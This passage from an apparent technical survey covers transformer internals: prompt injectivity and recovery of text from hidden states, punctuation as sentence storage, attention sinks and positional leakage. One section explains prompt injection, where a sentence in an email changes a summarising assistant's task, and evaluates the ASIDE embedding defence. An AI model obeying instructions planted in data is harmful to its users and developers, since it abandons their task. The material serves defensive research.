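2. **Random initialisation avoids them.** A draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once.
3. **Training does not create them.** A gradient step could in principle push many different starting points into the collision set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, outside another set with no volume, a step can stretch or bend the space of parameters but cannot flatten a region of it. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero.

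They then looked for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and a mixed collection, which gave about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

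Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two tokens have identical embeddings, replacing one with the other changes nothing. More generally, the theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has only 65,536 bits. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are such vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector, though a random search has practically no chance of finding a pair.

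Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the argument about training also leaves out the common practices of gradient clipping and low-precision updates. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at normal precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because von Strauss rounded the vectors themselves, while a model with 4-bit weights can still produce vectors with higher precision.

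Von Strauss also shows that rounding cannot merge any two vectors if the rounding step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the distance between the closest two vectors and d is the number of entries in each vector. For the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this limit is about 0.01 in the last layer and 0.000016 in the first.

### Distinct but hard to read

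If every prompt produces a different vector at the last position, that vector contains every property of the prompt, including a typo in the first line. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is present even when a probe fails to find it. They are right, but this also makes it nearly uninformative to show that a particular property is present at the last position. The important question is whether the differences between vectors are large enough for the network to use.

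In the addition model, Huang and colleagues examined the vector at the plus sign after the first layer. For a prompt that began with 982, the inputs with the closest vectors began with numbers such as 985 and 986, so the vector appeared to encode the first two digits. But the model seems to have made little use of that information. The vectors were nearly identical for all inputs, never differing by more than about 2 percent of their length, and replacing the vector with its average barely changed the model's predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the general relationship between what can be recovered from a vector and what the model uses for prediction as an open question.

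SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, can recover a prompt only if it has the vectors at every token position. It works from left to right, using the tokens it has already recovered to find the one next token that reproduces the next vector. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. A 20-token prompt requires at most about a million trials with this method. With only the last vector, there are around 10⁹⁴ candidate prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

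*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studied a gradient-based alternative to SIPIT that also requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position. On 10-token prompts from web text, it recovered 66.9 percent exactly in its baseline setting and 97.5 percent with a longer search over more candidates. SIPIT made no errors on the same kind of prompt and was at least 27 times faster. The new method recovered content words almost perfectly and failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. Both results come from short prompts and a small model, but they show that an operator who stores the vectors at every position is in effect storing the user's text.

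### Punctuation and small words

Any token position can carry information about the tokens before it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) tested which positions carry the most by training a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single position. The network reconstructed the text best from determiners such as "the" and from punctuation, and worst from nouns. This held across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

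They then deleted such tokens from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong-4k hides relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, GPT-4o deleted only the function words and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the four models they tested.

| Tokens deleted | MMLU, Llama-3-8B | MMLU, Mistral-7B | BABILong, Llama-3-8B | BABILong, Mistral-7B |
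| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| Function words | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Function words and punctuation | 35.1 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o's selection | 40.3 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models store context at these positions, but the losses are weak evidence for that. Deleting function words can change the meaning, since "flights to Rome" and "flights from Rome" become the same phrase. It also produces text unlike what the model usually saw in training and leaves fewer positions at which to compute. Deleting the tokens GPT-4o selected was supposed to control for changes in meaning, but on BABILong it hurt Mistral-7B slightly more than deleting every function word and punctuation mark. This suggests that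 some of the damage doesn't depend on how much storage the deletion removes.

A better test changes the internal vectors but not the text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They fine-tuned each to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the vectors at periods and question marks to zero to test whether those vectors were necessary, or set all the others to zero to test whether the punctuation vectors were sufficient.

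In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers. It was both in one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's, although it was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers. Part of the GPT-2 result may be due to the position of the punctuation rather than the punctuation itself. The example prompts end in a question mark, and a decoder-only model normally computes its answer from the last position, so whatever token is there has to contain the information needed for the answer by the late layers.

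The results for periods are more specific but harder to interpret. Zeroing the periods in any of GPT-2's first five layers reduced accuracy sharply. Yet in the fifth layer (layer 4, counting from zero), the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy. The periods therefore can't have held the only copy of the necessary information, and zeroing them must have done some other damage. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the remaining tokens "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy did fall as they restored more of those tokens. The softmax is one possible reason, since heads copy more from other tokens when a period stops drawing attention. Some periods also act as attention sinks, which can make them important regardless of what they store.

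Zeroing, like deletion, gives the network an input it never normally receives. Swapping vectors between two ordinary prompts mostly avoids this. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", and asked the model whether Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, such swaps produced the other prompt's answer about 20 percent of the time in most layers, but about 60 percent of the time in layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence without its period worked well in early layers but had lost most of its effect by layer 4. This is good evidence that the sentence's content moves to the period and that the model then uses it there. Swapping the period had almost no effect in Gemma, so not all models do this.

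How could one vector describe a whole sentence? Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would not be enough, because "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models combine each word with its role:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b turn the total into a vector of the right size.

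They first tested this on small transformers that had to pass a list of up to six letters through the vector at a single position. When they replaced that vector with one from the formula, the models produced the whole correct output at least 97 percent of the time on average in each of three tasks. They then fitted the formula to the vectors at period tokens in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters, and report that it works for all of them. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The good fit at the period shows that one position can hold a sentence's words and their arrangement, but it doesn't prove that the model normally reads the sentence from there.

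### Instructions and data in the same attention

This mixing is a reason for anyone interpreting a network to be careful with labels, and it can also be a security problem, for example in an assistant that summarises emails. The assistant's prompt contains the developer's instructions and data such as the text of an email. The developer wants the email to affect what the summary says, but not to change the task. If a sentence in the email does change the task, that is leakage, which security researchers call prompt injection when it is deliberate.

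Developers usually mark each segment with special tokens or a written explanation. These marks are just more input, and the same attention heads process the vectors on both sides of them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such marks useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) tries to build the distinction between instructions and data into the architecture. It rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of entries (x, y) into (−y, x), so a word in data enters the network as a vector perpendicular to the one it has in an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues applied it to six existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

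A model scores well on separation if it follows an unrelated instruction placed in the instruction segment but does not follow it when it is placed in the data segment. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with ordinary embeddings, special markers and a written explanation of the segments. On four tests of instructions planted in data, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, 15.3 to 8.8, 45.6 to 28.1, and 45 to 36. ASIDE failed in some cases. On the last test, for example, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45 to 50 percent.

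With ASIDE, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly before the first layer, and the two stayed easier to separate in later layers than with the other designs. With an earlier method that adds a learned offset to data embeddings, the probe's accuracy also began at 100 percent but then fell to about the level of the standard model. The network also uses the distinction. When Zverev and colleagues gave instruction embeddings to an instruction planted in the data segment, the model followed it almost twice as often.

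ASIDE needs the surrounding software to know which tokens are data, and its tests cover only single exchanges. It labels the data tokens but doesn't stop vectors from mixing, because heads at instruction positions and in the answer can still copy from those tokens. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) identifies this shared attention as one of three reasons why a model with shared embeddings and no enforced separation cannot block every prompt injection. The others are that shared representations don't reliably reveal where a token came from, and that finite training cannot cover every way of phrasing an instruction. ASIDE makes a token's origin much easier to read, but whether the model acts on that label still depends on its training.

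## Attention sinks: unused attention or a broadcast channel

In many trained transformers, a few positions, called attention sinks, receive most of the attention from the others, even when their text has little to do with what follows. In a language model, the main sink is usually the first token, which is often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that the software adds to every prompt. Periods and line breaks can also become sinks. Attention moves information between positions, but how much a sink sends also depends on its value vector, so heavy attention alone does not make it a major source of information.

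### Why sinks form

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. Take a head that looks for an opening bracket in a text of 99 tokens that has none. If every token scores 0, each gets about 1 percent of the attention, and the head adds the average of 99 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Now add a sink that scores 8. Its weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99) ≈ 2,981 / 3,080 ≈ 0.97,

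and the other 99 tokens share the remaining 3 percent. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a thirtieth of what it was, so the head is almost silent. The head can still do its job when there is a match. If one of the 99 tokens is an opening bracket and scores 12, it gets 98 percent of the weight and the sink gets 2 percent.

If the sink's value vector has an ordinary size instead, the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink. The attention map looks the same in both cases.

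In 2019, before the term "attention sink" existed, Clark and colleagues noticed that many heads in BERT, an early language model, attended almost exclusively to a separator token. They suggested that these heads were performing a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that has no effect. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, after finding that tokens in large language models attend strongly to the first token. They used this finding to let a model drop older text from its memory without losing quality, as long as it keeps the sinks.

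### Massive activations

Sinks often coincide with massive activations, a few entries in a position's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how one leads to the other.

Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The 14th block adds the massive activations, and the residual stream carries them forward until the 70th and 72nd blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The feed-forward block that creates them amplifies one direction, and its output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. The first token nearly always lines up with this direction. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. In seven Llama and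 Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

Before each attention block, these models rescale every vector to a fixed length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 3,000, one is 1,000 and the rest are 1. Rescaling it to a length of 64 turns these entries into about 61, 20 and 0.02. The ratio between the large entries is nearly the same in every sink with massive activations, and rescaling makes most of what distinguished these tokens very small. Heads therefore receive almost the same input from each of these sinks and can learn to give that input a high score.

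But sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
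| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Entry-by-entry squashing in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |

Two of the changes removed most of the massive activations but left plenty of sinks. When the model was trained only on later positions, massive activations grew tenfold and sinks became rare. Sun and colleagues conclude that heads use sinks mainly to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The result for small heads suggests that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

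### Competing accounts

In the no-op account, a sink carries no information, and a head attends to it to avoid adding any output. In the broadcast account, a sink has a substantial value vector, which it distributes to many positions. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks "catch, tag, and release" tokens, marking those that attend to them so that later layers can find the tokens again. *What Are You Sinking?* (2025) argues that sinks give the network a stable coordinate system. This is compatible with the broadcast account, since a fixed vector shared by many positions could serve as a reference point.

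These accounts may apply to different sinks. Zhang and colleagues accept that the first token mostly provides a constant bias or switches heads off, and suggest that tagging explains sinks that appear later in the text.

### Tagging tokens to compute an average

To illustrate tagging, Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that averages the numbers after a separator, wherever the separator occurs. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1), where the second entry is its tag. The separator enters as (0, −s), where s is large, in this example 30. For the sequence 5, 1, separator, 2, 3, the correct answer is 2.5.

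1. **Catch.** In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The 3 scores 30 with the separator and at most 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 with any number, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The same happens to the 2. The causal mask prevents the 5 and the 1 from attending to the separator.
2. **Tag.** The value matrix deletes a vector's first entry and flips the sign of its second, so the separator's value vector is (0, 30). Adding this to the 2 and the 3 changes their tags from −1 to 29. The 5 and the 1 can copy only from numbers before the separator, whose value vectors are (0, 1), so their tags become 0. The separator copies from itself, and its tag also becomes 0.
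3. **Release.** In the second layer, the score between two tokens is the product of their tags. The last token scores 29 × 29 = 841 with the 2 and with itself, and 0 with everything else. It splits its attention equally between the 2 and the 3, and copies only their first entries. The output is 2.5.

As s grows without limit, this gives the exact average for any sequence of numbers. Zhang and colleagues' proof starts from these weights and checks that they work, which shows that tagging is one way to compute the average. It doesn't establish their claim that averaging necessitates the mechanism, because other networks might compute the average differently. The later conference version, *Attention Sinks*, makes the weaker claim that tagging can solve a problem of this kind and emerges when a network trains on it.

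The separator sends the same vector to every token that attends to it, so the vector contains no information about the numbers. It only marks whether a token comes before or after the separator. A tag of 29 means "after" and a tag of 0 means "before", so each token receives one bit of information.

The evidence from real models is less precise. Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in one head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, and the head's outputs fell into two clusters according to which sink a token attended to. Similar clusters were still visible 14 layers later. But a token can only attend to a sink that comes before it, so the clusters might partly reflect position in the text.

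They then removed half of the model's weights with each of three pruning methods. Their own method, OATS, keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix, and deleting that part from an attention layer eliminated the layer's sinks. The two standard methods keep no such part, and they lost some sinks that OATS preserved. The three pruned models did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions when the prompt had no worked examples, but the OATS model outperformed the others as more were added. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, but the evidence is weak because the methods also differ in many weights that have nothing to do with sinks.

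*Attention Sinks* adds that probes on the tags can recover meaningful properties, such as whether a statement is true. This shows that the tags contain that information, but not that the model uses it.

### Telling an empty sink from a broadcast

An attention map cannot show whether a head is silent or broadcasting. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use two measurements to tell these cases apart.

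One is the length of the sink's value vector compared with those of other tokens. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention and the head's output has a length of at most δ, then the length of the sink's value vector v satisfies

||v|| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε),

where V is the length of the longest value vector in the sequence. For the head that looks for brackets, ε is about 0.03. If V is 1 and the output is no longer than 0.05, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.085 long. A head that attends strongly to one position can therefore be silent only if that position's value vector is small. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one.

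The other measurement is the stable rank of what the head adds across all positions. If each row of a matrix is the vector added at one position, the stable rank is the sum of the matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. If two positions receive (3, 0) and (3, 0), the stable rank is 18 / 18 = 1. If they receive (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 18 / 9 = 2. A stable rank near 1 means that every position receives approximately a multiple of the same vector. Fesser and colleagues classify a sink as a no-op if its value vector is very short, and as a broadcast if its value vector has an ordinary length and the stable rank is about 1.

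They checked that these signatures match what sinks do by training small networks on tasks that require either a no-op or a broadcast. In the no-op task, a single head received sequences of 32 random vectors. It had to leave some unchanged and reduce the others to zero, and it could use the first position as a sink. Positions that needed no change gave the sink 99.3 percent of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2 percent. The sink's value vector was about 1/125 the length of an ordinary one.

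Setting the sink's value vector to zero had almost no effect, and the network's error stayed at 0.019. When Fesser and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary value vector, the error rose to 0.50, so the attention could have transmitted a large signal if the original vector had contained one. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.14, because the head then had to mix in other tokens.

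The broadcast task required a two-layer network to find one source token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The source was the token with the largest component along a fixed direction, so its location varied. Both layers learned to attend to it, giving it 93 percent of the attention in layer 1 and 97 percent in layer 2. To see which layer carried the content, Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value vector with one from another sequence, the donor, and left the attention weights unchanged. If the vector carries the content, the network should give the answer containing the donor's source token. The table shows the error against that answer.

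| Replacement for the source's value vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| The value vector of the donor's source | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| An ordinary value vector from the donor | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| Zero | 6.88 | 3.15 |

The swap transferred the donor's content in layer 2, but only when that content came from the donor's source token. The change in the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the change that a perfect transfer would produce. The same swap had very little effect in layer 1, but zeroing the source's value vector did even more damage there than in layer 2, so the network needs something from that position. A sink can therefore attract most of the attention and be essential to the task without carrying the content that the network distributes.

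### Both kinds in vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues then applied their tests to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. These models have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. Many also have a CLS token, which collects a summary of the image.

In several of these models, the CLS token is the main sink in the early layers, and ordinary patches are the main sinks in deeper ones. Sinks appear only in certain heads. In the large version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, some heads have a sink on almost 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

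The giant version of DINOv2 contains both no-op and broadcast sinks. The no-op sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The broadcast sinks, mostly in deeper layers, have value vectors of normal length and a stable rank near 1. As this division predicts, zeroing the value vectors of no-op sinks barely changed the network's final description of the patches, while zeroing those of broadcast sinks changed it substantially.

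However, swaps between images gave a different result from those in the toy network. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value vector with the one from a different image, the effect was much smaller than when they inserted an ordinary value vector. The sinks they tested therefore distribute roughly the same vector for every image. The network depends on this vector, but it carries little information about the image and acts more like a constant that the network has learned to add. The evidence that a sink can transfer specific content still comes only from the toy network.

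### What sinks in language models pass on

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied how language models detect absolute position in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, and as part of that study they looked for content in the sinks of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They ran the models on 64 Wikipedia passages about four topics and trained probes to identify the topic from the vector at each position. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

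The probes scored 22 percent at the strongest sinks in Qwen, which received 95 to 99 percent of the attention in some heads. The best scores, 40 to 42 percent, came from positions in Mistral that received less than 1 percent of the attention. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that sinks do not aggregate content.

The probe results are noisy, though. With only 64 passages, an accuracy at chance level has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The highest scores were the best of thousands of combinations of layer and position, so some of their advantage may be luck. Elsewhere the paper reports accuracies of 31 to 37 percent at sink positions, but some of these come from a BOS token at position 0, where the vector is identical for every passage and a probe can only guess.

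The identical vectors at position 0 are much better evidence than the probes. Position 0 attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own token. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through Mistral and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which both begin every prompt with BOS, and the vectors at position 0 did not vary in any layer they measured. A sink in that position cannot contain the topic of the text that follows.

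Qwen does not add a BOS token, so its first position holds whatever token the text begins with. To test whether heads pass on information about this token, Ruscio and colleagues made 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. They measured each head's output at position 64 along the direction in which it varied most. The identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance in this measurement for two heads in layer 5, and 17 percent for a third head. The other heads among the 20 that attended most to the sink did not give usable results.

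These two heads gave position 0 nearly 100 percent of the attention from position 64, so their output there is almost entirely the first token's value vector. The R² figures add less than they seem to, because only the first token differed between the prompts and all the variation in a head's output had to come from it. R² is also a ratio, so it can be high even if the variation is tiny. Ruscio and colleagues do not report the length of the value vectors or test whether later layers use the signal. The signal could convey at most about 17 bits, enough to identify one token in Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 152,000, and it conveys none in a model whose input always begins with BOS.

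They also argue that sinks attach to a token rather than a position. When they moved BOS to position 8, that position received 92 percent of the attention in Llama's strongest sink head and 94 percent in Mistral's. But position 0 in Llama still received 59 percent in the head that attended to it most. Replacing BOS with an uncommon word cut the attention to position 0 in Llama to under 5 percent. For Mistral they report only that it was under 40 percent, which doesn't show a reduction because it was 27 percent with BOS in place.

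This seems hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that almost any token produces massive activations in the first position. The two groups measured different things in different Llama models, and the training experiments show that massive activations don't guarantee sinks. Qwen also forms a very strong sink at position 0 without any BOS token. Both position and token probably matter, to a degree that depends on how the model was exposed to BOS in training.

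### How far the results agree

The studies of vision and language models report mostly compatible findings, although they use the opposing terms "broadcast" and "content-free". A constant vector can be both, because many positions can receive it even though it carries no content. In DINOv2, broadcast sinks send out nearly the same vector for every image. In Llama and Mistral, the heads that attend most to the sink produce similar outputs from prompt to prompt. For the top tenth of heads by attention to the sink, the average cosine similarity is 0.66 in Llama and 0.49 in Mistral, compared with 0.14 and 0.06 for the bottom tenth.

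The type of model explains another part of the difference. A patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image before it becomes a sink, so it could in principle gather information about the image and distribute it. The first token of a language model cannot gather information from other tokens, and whether it acts as a no-op or a constant bias depends on the length of its value vector, which the topic probes do not measure.

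It is unsettled whether later sinks in language models carry information, because the causal mask lets them draw on everything before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes one class of later sinks, found in 11 model families. They mostly arise in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and attract less attention than the first token does. Some evidence suggests that not every sink in a language model is empty. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents a classifier that detects false statements from the amount of attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, even though its input contains no information about their length. Researchers could investigate what such sinks carry by swapping their value vectors between prompts, as Fesser and colleagues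 did between images.

Even a constant sink can help convey information, because the attention it receives depends on the scores of the other tokens, as in the network that adds three-digit numbers. If the sink in the bracket example has a substantial value vector, the amount of that vector in the head's output indicates whether there was a match.

### Gates, registers and a separate pathway

If heads use sinks to output almost nothing, a more direct way of doing so should make sinks unnecessary. A gate can do this by multiplying a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector at the current position. In Sun and colleagues' language models, a separate gate for each entry of a head's output reduced the sink ratio from 46 to 4.5 percent, and a single gate for each head reduced it to 6.4 percent. Perplexity hardly changed. Gates with fixed values left the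 ratio above 40 percent. The ability to switch a head off for some inputs and not others therefore replaces sinks, which strongly supports the no-op account in these models.

Gating had a different effect in vision transformers. Fesser and colleagues trained four models on photographs from ImageNet and counted sinks in 368 heads of each. They also tried a global pathway, which averages information from all positions and adds the average back to each one, without using any position as a hub. A penalty discouraged attention from sending the same vector to every position. The table gives sinks per image, ImageNet accuracy, and a score for labelling objects in images from the VOC dataset.

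| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet (%) | VOC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Gates, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 61.0 |

The standard model had few no-op sinks, and gating eliminated them. These counts include any head in which at least 90 percent of positions give one token half or more of their attention. Under a stricter rule that requires this of every position, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gating has almost nothing to remove. The increase in broadcast sinks is more robust, because they still rise from 0.02 to 1.56 per image under the stricter rule.

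Some of these sinks may not broadcast, because Fesser and colleagues classified them for this count only by the length of their value vectors. A gated head could attend to a sink with a long value vector and then close its gate, which would block the head's output. They also trained only one model of each kind, and the two with the global pathway started from a different initial setting, so small differences in the scores mean little.

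Registers are extra tokens that designers add to a vision transformer's input and discard at the end. They start from learned vectors that do not depend on the image. In a version of DINOv2 giant with four registers, these tokens take over most of the attention that CLS and the patches would otherwise receive as sinks. Most registers act as no-ops and a smaller group broadcasts, so both functions move to the registers rather than disappear. In a separate set of models, with three training runs for each design, registers still raised the VOC score from 43.8 to 49.9 percent and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Xiao and colleagues' work on language models uses a similar learned token at the start of the text, which absorbs the attention that would otherwise go to the first word.

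Providing another route for shared information is not enough to keep it out of attention. When Fesser and colleagues added the global pathway to their toy broadcast network, the network kept using attention, and a single position in layer 2 still received 91 percent of it. This share fell to 6 percent only with the penalty. With the penalty applied, swapping the pathway's contents between sequences transferred the donor's content, and removing attention had little effect on the output.

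## Shared normalisation, routing and batching

A global pathway is designed to share information between positions, but many routine steps in a network have a similar effect unintentionally. The network computes one number, such as a total or a maximum, from several items and uses it to rescale, select or round each of them. Every item's result then depends on all the others. The items may be entries in one vector, positions in a text, images in a training batch or requests from different customers.

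### Entries in one vector

Most current language models rescale the vector at each position before every attention block and MLP. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides every entry by

√((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d),

where d is the number of entries. For the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) the divisor is 1, so nothing changes. If the last entry rises to 8, the mean of the squares becomes 67/4 = 16.75 and the divisor becomes 4.09. The first entry then falls from 1 to 0.24. A component that reads only the first entry has received information about the last one.

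It receives very little, though. The divisor rescales all the entries equally, so it leaves the vector's direction unchanged and does not reveal which entry grew. In a wide vector, a single entry also has to be very large to change the divisor much. Among 4,096 entries of 1, raising one to 8 lowers the others by less than 1 percent, and it would have to reach about 111 to halve them. Massive activations easily exceed that level. RMSNorm uses only the entries at one position, so it moves no information between positions.

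### Positions in a text

The softmax in attention divides by a total over many positions. Rotary position encoding, which Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use, is supposed to give attention only relative distances. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score between positions i and j depends on position only through i − j. Two tokens get the same score at positions 100 and 103 as at positions 0 and 3, provided their vectors before rotation don't change.

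The softmax brings absolute position back. If each score is a function f of the distance alone, the attention weight is

a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Z(i), with Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i)).

The causal mask stops the sum at the current position, so Z(i) has i + 1 terms. Suppose that exp(f) is 1 at distance 0 and halves with every step back. A token's attention weight on itself is then 1 at position 0, 0.67 at position 1, 0.57 at position 2 and 0.5002 at position 10, and it never falls below 0.5. Z(i) therefore depends strongly on position at the start of a text and hardly at all later on.

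Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position shows up in attention. For each head, they fitted one regression that allows a separate value for every distance i − j, and a second that also includes i and j themselves. Their metric is the difference in explained variance,

ΔR² = R²(distance and position) − R²(distance only).

They removed the mask from the trained models to isolate its contribution. Every position then attends to all 256 tokens, so the total has the same number of terms at each position. They attribute any remaining leakage to the residual stream, which can carry position information from earlier layers into the queries and keys. The table shows the average ΔR² across heads.

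| Position of the query | Llama-3.2-3B, with mask | Without | Mistral-7B, with mask | Without | Qwen-2.5-3B, with mask | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5 to 11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12 to 24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25 to 49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

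At the first five positions, the mask accounts for 62 percent of the leakage in Llama, 49 percent in Mistral and 80 percent in Qwen. From position 25 on, absolute position explains less than 2 percent of the variance in all three models. Random tokens gave about the same result as ordinary text, as expected if the leakage comes from arithmetic rather than content.

The exact shares are less certain than the mechanism. They are valid only if the contributions of the two sources add up, but removing the mask from a model trained with it also changes the vectors in every later layer. At positions 5 to 11 in Llama and Mistral, leakage was slightly higher without the mask, which would give the mask a negative share. In addition, ΔR² is defined using scores before the softmax, which the softmax total in the same layer cannot affect. Yet removing the mask lowered ΔR² even in the first layer, where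 those scores depend only on the embeddings, so the measurements presumably use the weights after the softmax.

The residual-stream part of the leakage is hard to localise. Switching off the rotation made ΔR² two to three times larger, so the rotation normally hides some of the position information in the stream. Replacing the embedding of the beginning-of-sequence token removed 40 percent of the residual-stream part at the first five positions in Llama. But deleting the one direction that best predicts position reduced total leakage by only 3 percent. Zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8 percent, while zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17 percent. Ruscio and colleagues show that the leaked position information is present, but not that it changes a model's answers.

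### Future tokens

The causal mask stops attention from reading later tokens, but it does not cover every operation. In most mixture-of-experts models, a token goes to the experts that its own vector scores highest. Popular experts can then receive far more tokens than others, which slows computation and leaves some experts with too little training. In Expert Choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, each expert instead takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens from a pool, so every expert has the same load.

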